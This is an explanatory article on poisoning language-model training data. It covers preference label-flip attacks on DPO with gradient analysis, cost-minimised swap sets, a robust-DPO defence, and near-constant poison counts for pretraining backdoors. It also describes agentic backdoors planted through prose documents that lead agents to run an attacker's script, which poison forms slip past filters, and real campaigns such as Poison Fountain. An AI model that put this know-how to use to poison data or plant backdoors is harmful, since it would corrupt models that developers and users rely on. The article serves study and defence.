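For rare kinds of input, however, the limit is strict. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs for good accuracy occur in only a few training examples. A model needs a lot of data to learn such a feature, so $n$ is large and a small amount of poison is enough. Splitting the data among many models makes this worse. If only 30 pictures in a dataset show a certain kind of truck, at most 30 of 1,000 models will be trained on one.

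## Do the same rules hold for language models?

A language model usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it trains on example requests with good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, each pair marked to show which answer an annotator preferred. An annotator who can't edit the answers can still swap the marks, which is the closest equivalent to a label flip.

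### What one swapped preference does

Developers first used such pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then trained the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a request $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where

$$z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

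Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse this loss for a log-linear model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features $\psi$ and scores it by multiplying them by weights $\theta$. Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the two answers' features. With the correct marks, the pair's gradient is $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)\,v$. With the marks swapped, it is $\beta\sigma(z)\,v$. The swap therefore adds exactly

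$$\beta v$$

whatever the current weights are. If $\sigma(z)$ is 0.9, the multiplier on $\beta v$ goes from −0.1 to 0.9, and if it is 0.5, from −0.5 to 0.5. The change is 1 both times, just as a flip in logistic regression always adds or subtracts the input. In a full neural network the features change during training, so the shift generally depends on the current parameters.

Swapping the labels on two answers barely changes the gradient when the answers are nearly identical, because $v$ is close to zero, and changes it most when they are very different. If every feature vector has norm at most 1, a single swap shifts the total gradient by at most $2\beta$.

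### Choosing which preferences to swap

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at those weights, which measures how hard the clean pairs pull away from them. The attacker needs a set of swaps $F$ whose shifts cancel that pull:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i = -g^\dagger$$

This takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ swaps. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a pull of $\|g^\dagger\| = 20$, the minimum is 100 swaps. The pull is a sum over all the clean pairs, so doubling the amount of clean data of the same kind roughly doubles the minimum.

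The shifts also have to line up. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of $K$ swaps can reach the target exactly if

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

where $B$ is the largest shift from any one swap and $\mu$ is the largest similarity in direction between any two shifts, ignoring sign. With $B = 1$, ten swaps can cancel a pull of at most 3.2 if their directions are unrelated ($\mu = 0$), 5.3 if $\mu = 0.2$, and 10 if they are identical. A varied dataset is therefore harder to attack, though two near-duplicate comparisons are enough to push $\mu$ close to 1 and make this guarantee much weaker.

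Finding the right swaps is a hard search problem in general. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, two search methods each recovered a seven-swap attack exactly, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. The retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. But Yang and colleagues had picked the seven swaps first and derived the target from them, so a solution was certain to exist. The experiment shows that an attacker can find such a solution quickly, but not how many behaviours an attacker could reach with seven swaps, which is already 14% of the data.

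Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels an annotator must swap to produce a chosen reward function. If the reward model's features are fixed, the labels affect training only through a weighted total of the feature differences, so different sets of swaps with the same total produce the same reward function. With a single feature, for example, swapping one pair that differs by 1 has the same effect as swapping ten pairs that differ by 0.1. A dataset with many more pairs than features offers many such substitutions, and standard optimisation software can find the set with the fewest swaps. In simulations, this began to reduce the number of swaps when there were about five times as many pairs as features.

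The researchers then took an existing attack that swaps 5% of preferences to make a model write longer answers, and removed as many swaps as they could. They tuned whole language models with DPO, so the features could change during training, although the theory assumes they are fixed. The datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, with 73,907 pairs, and HH-RLHF, with 160,800.

| Dataset and model | Swaps left, from 5% | Extra answer length, original attack | Extra answer length, fewer swaps |
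| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 4.3% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 4.5% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 4.6% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3.5% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 3.5% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 4.0% | 163% | 127% |

The method reduced the number of swaps more on the larger dataset, as the theory predicts, but the attack was also weaker there. Only the drop for Phi-3.5-mini is clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty. On a third dataset, which had fewer pairs than the models had features, the method did not reduce the number of swaps. Overall, it lets an existing attack use up to 30% fewer swaps, but the attack still needs several thousand on HH-RLHF.

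### A defence that doesn't look for the attacker

The fixed shift is also useful to a defender. Its size, $\beta\|v\|$, is the same whichever answer is marked "better", so an attacker who can only swap marks can't change it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) computes this size for every pair before training and deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest values, where $K$ is the most swaps the defender expects. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version involves identifying which pairs the attacker swapped.

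Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, ten of which could shift the gradient by 1.5 each and the rest by at most 0.5. Ten swaps could shift the average gradient by 0.015 without a defence, but by only about 0.005 after the defender deletes those ten pairs. Deleting them also changes what the model learns from honest data, and the guarantee has to include that change.

The experiments used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset with 30% of the preferences swapped. The measure is the divergence between the tuned model's answers and those of a model tuned on clean data, so lower is better. When the attacker swapped the pairs with the largest possible effect, deletion cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This is close to the best case for the defence, since the attacker chose the same pairs that the defender deletes.

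The gain was much smaller against swaps aimed at a particular target. A model with an extra penalty for moving away from its starting weights had a divergence of 0.1296, and adding deletion reduced that to 0.1176. In tests on three datasets, the penalised versions outperformed ordinary DPO when 20–30% of preferences were swapped, but with fewer swaps the defence could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks, so a developer facing a few malicious annotators may be better off without the defence.

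### Why a swapped preference looks normal

A swapped preference is less obvious than a truck labelled as a deer. It ranks the better answer below one that may be almost as good, and honest annotators often do the same. Under the standard statistical model of preferences, if 60% of people prefer answer A, an honest annotator will still mark B as better 40% of the time.

Measured agreement on preference labels is fairly low. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, an early preference-tuned model from 2022, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labeled its preference data about 63% of the time.

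If every comparison were equally contested, 73% agreement would mean that an honest annotator goes against the majority view about 16% of the time. If an attacker then swaps 5,000 of 100,000 preferences at random, about 15,200 of the untouched preferences go against the majority anyway, and the attack adds about 4,200 more. Even a detector given the majority view on every pair would flag about 19,400 preferences, of which only 22% were swapped.

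Checking annotators may work better than checking single comparisons. Someone who swaps preferences to make a model's answers longer will favour long answers more than other annotators do. But to see this reliably, the developer has to give the same pairs to several people, which costs more.

### Poison rates in instruction tuning

Clean-label backdoors in images usually need more poisoned data than dirty-label ones, and the same seems to be true for text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that succeeded 90% of the time with 0.145% of the data poisoned when the labels were wrong, but needed 1.5% when they were right.

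Those figures come from a 2023 paper by Zeng and colleagues (not the group behind Narcissus), who selected the most useful examples to poison. Their 0.145% amounts to about ten examples. They studied text classification, where each text has one label, so the tenfold gap isn't a measurement of instruction tuning. For instruction tuning, Fendley and colleagues' review cites Wan and colleagues, who tried to make models treat names such as James Bond or Joe Biden as positive. Clean-label poison was again less effective than dirty-label poison at the same rate, but the review doesn't give the size of the gap.

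The distinction is also less clear when the "label" is a whole written answer. In one study in the review, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to give a model a slant that spread beyond the topics in those answers. A slanted answer to a political question isn't wrong in the way that labeling a truck "deer" is wrong. Fendley and colleagues suggest measuring how often people would disagree with the attacker's labels, instead of sorting attacks into two kinds.

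### A near-constant number of documents

Most of the results so far give the poison as a share of the training data. If an attacker always needed the same share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This half included every size, and its largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as its smallest. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

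Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then hundreds of random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

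Other backdoors behaved similarly. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger could make the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They cite work by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples gave chosen phrases a negative association.

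As in the model with one extra input, clean text without the trigger doesn't affect what the model learns about the trigger, so adding more of it changes little. But an attacker who wants to change a model's answers in general must swap more preferences as the dataset grows, because the clean data counteract the change.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that may belong to that second group. The attack makes a model strongly favor something, such as Catholicism, when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The post presents this as evidence that the share of poisoned examples matters, but the comparison isn't decisive, because 2,000 poisoned examples might have been more than enough. Keeping the number of poisoned examples at 2,000 and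 adding clean ones would be a better test.

### What this means for filters

A defender who judges safety by the poisoned share of the training data will be misled. If 0.0035% counts as negligible, the largest model's training set could hold about 5,400 poisoned documents, more than 20 times what the attack needed. Small shares are also a problem for methods that look for an unusual group. The guarantee for spectral signatures required a gap of 24.5 standard deviations at 1% poison, and the same formula requires about 1,900 at 0.00016%.

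A filter that scores each document separately can still help. If the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set contains about 155 million of them. A filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean text would flag 225 poisoned documents and 1.5 million clean ones. Nobody could read them all, since any detector produces far more false alarms than correct detections when poison is rare. But the developer could delete them, losing 1% of the text and leaving 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed.

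The attacker can respond by writing more poisoned documents. With 2,500 of them, the same filter would leave 250, enough for the attack to work again. The developer would have to catch 96% to get down to 100. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that companies should check their data sources more carefully, as a manufacturer would check its supply chain, filter the data more strictly, and test the finished model.

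Developers also train models further after pretraining. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this later training, but they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer, using only clean data for instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script.

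Poisoned documents written as ordinary prose worked far more often than those written as transcripts. The transcripts showed an assistant responding to the trigger with the harmful command, while the prose documents, such as technical notes, stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the prose version worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model (4 billion parameters), compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habitual response more easily than it corrects a false belief.

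These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Also, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues didn't report results for the more effective file-path trigger with 2,500 documents. So a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, but the evidence that so few can produce a dangerous agent after full training is much weaker.

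### Which text looks suspicious

Text has no close equivalent of faint noise. Changing every pixel slightly leaves a picture looking the same, but adding the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attackers therefore try to keep the text natural rather than the change small. Fendley and colleagues describe several defenses. ONION, the one tested most often in attack papers, deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. CUBE looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal features, much as activation clustering does for images. Back-translation turns a text into Chinese and back to try to remove odd sentence structures.

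| Form of poison | What a reader sees | How automatic checks do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds of random tokens | Obvious nonsense | Probably easy to catch, since the text is so unnatural |
| One rare word or odd string | A word that doesn't belong | ONION targets this, but several such words together can defeat it |
| An added grammatical sentence | Little, if it suits the topic | Gets past ONION |
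| Unusual sentence structure or style | Slightly odd phrasing | Gets past ONION; CUBE can catch style, and back-translation weakens structure triggers |
| A false rule in ordinary prose | A plausible technical note | No fixed format to search for |
| Swapped preference | An ordinary difference of opinion | Hard to separate from honest disagreement |

The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues belong in the first row. The experiment shows how few documents a backdoor needs, but provides little evidence about whether those documents would reach a model whose developer removes unreadable text. The prose documents used by Hu and colleagues are much harder to filter in principle. The researchers argue that such text contains little that a filter could detect, though they don't give a detection rate. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run,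 since even a well-hidden trigger has to produce a harmful command.

### Outside the laboratory

Some people are already trying to poison commercial models. Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. When AI companies' web crawlers follow the links, they receive what the project calls a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The members say they want to damage AI systems because they regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity.

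This is an indiscriminate attack, so the figure of 250 documents probably doesn't apply. Correct code on the same subjects would counteract the faulty code, so the project would need to supply a noticeable share of that code to make a model worse at programming. Developers can also run code and discard what fails, which they can't do with prose. When the project started, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether companies could easily filter the data out. A small effect could be hard to notice. A person quoted in Fortune said that a "handicapped" model is harder to detect than one that doesn't respond at all.

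There is better evidence that propaganda has reached training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The audit found pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of items, and further signs that language models had taken in such material. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly an attempt to influence language models. But finding a page in an archive doesn't show that a developer kept it after filtering, or that it changed a model's answers.

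The clearest effects on public products probably came from live web search. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a writer who falsely claimed on a new web page to be the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. A new model could not have been trained on the page that quickly, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked it up.

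In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to activists who post false claims on Reddit for AI systems to pick up, and partly to the system combining its sources badly. The false posts reached the answer through search, so a company can fix this kind of error by blocking a page.

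None of these cases shows that poisoned training data changed how a deployed model behaves. To show that, someone would at least have to get the false claim or the faulty code from a model with web search turned off, and then rule out that the model made the mistake on its own. The developer could find out by training a second copy without the suspect pages, but outsiders have neither the data nor the computing power to do so.
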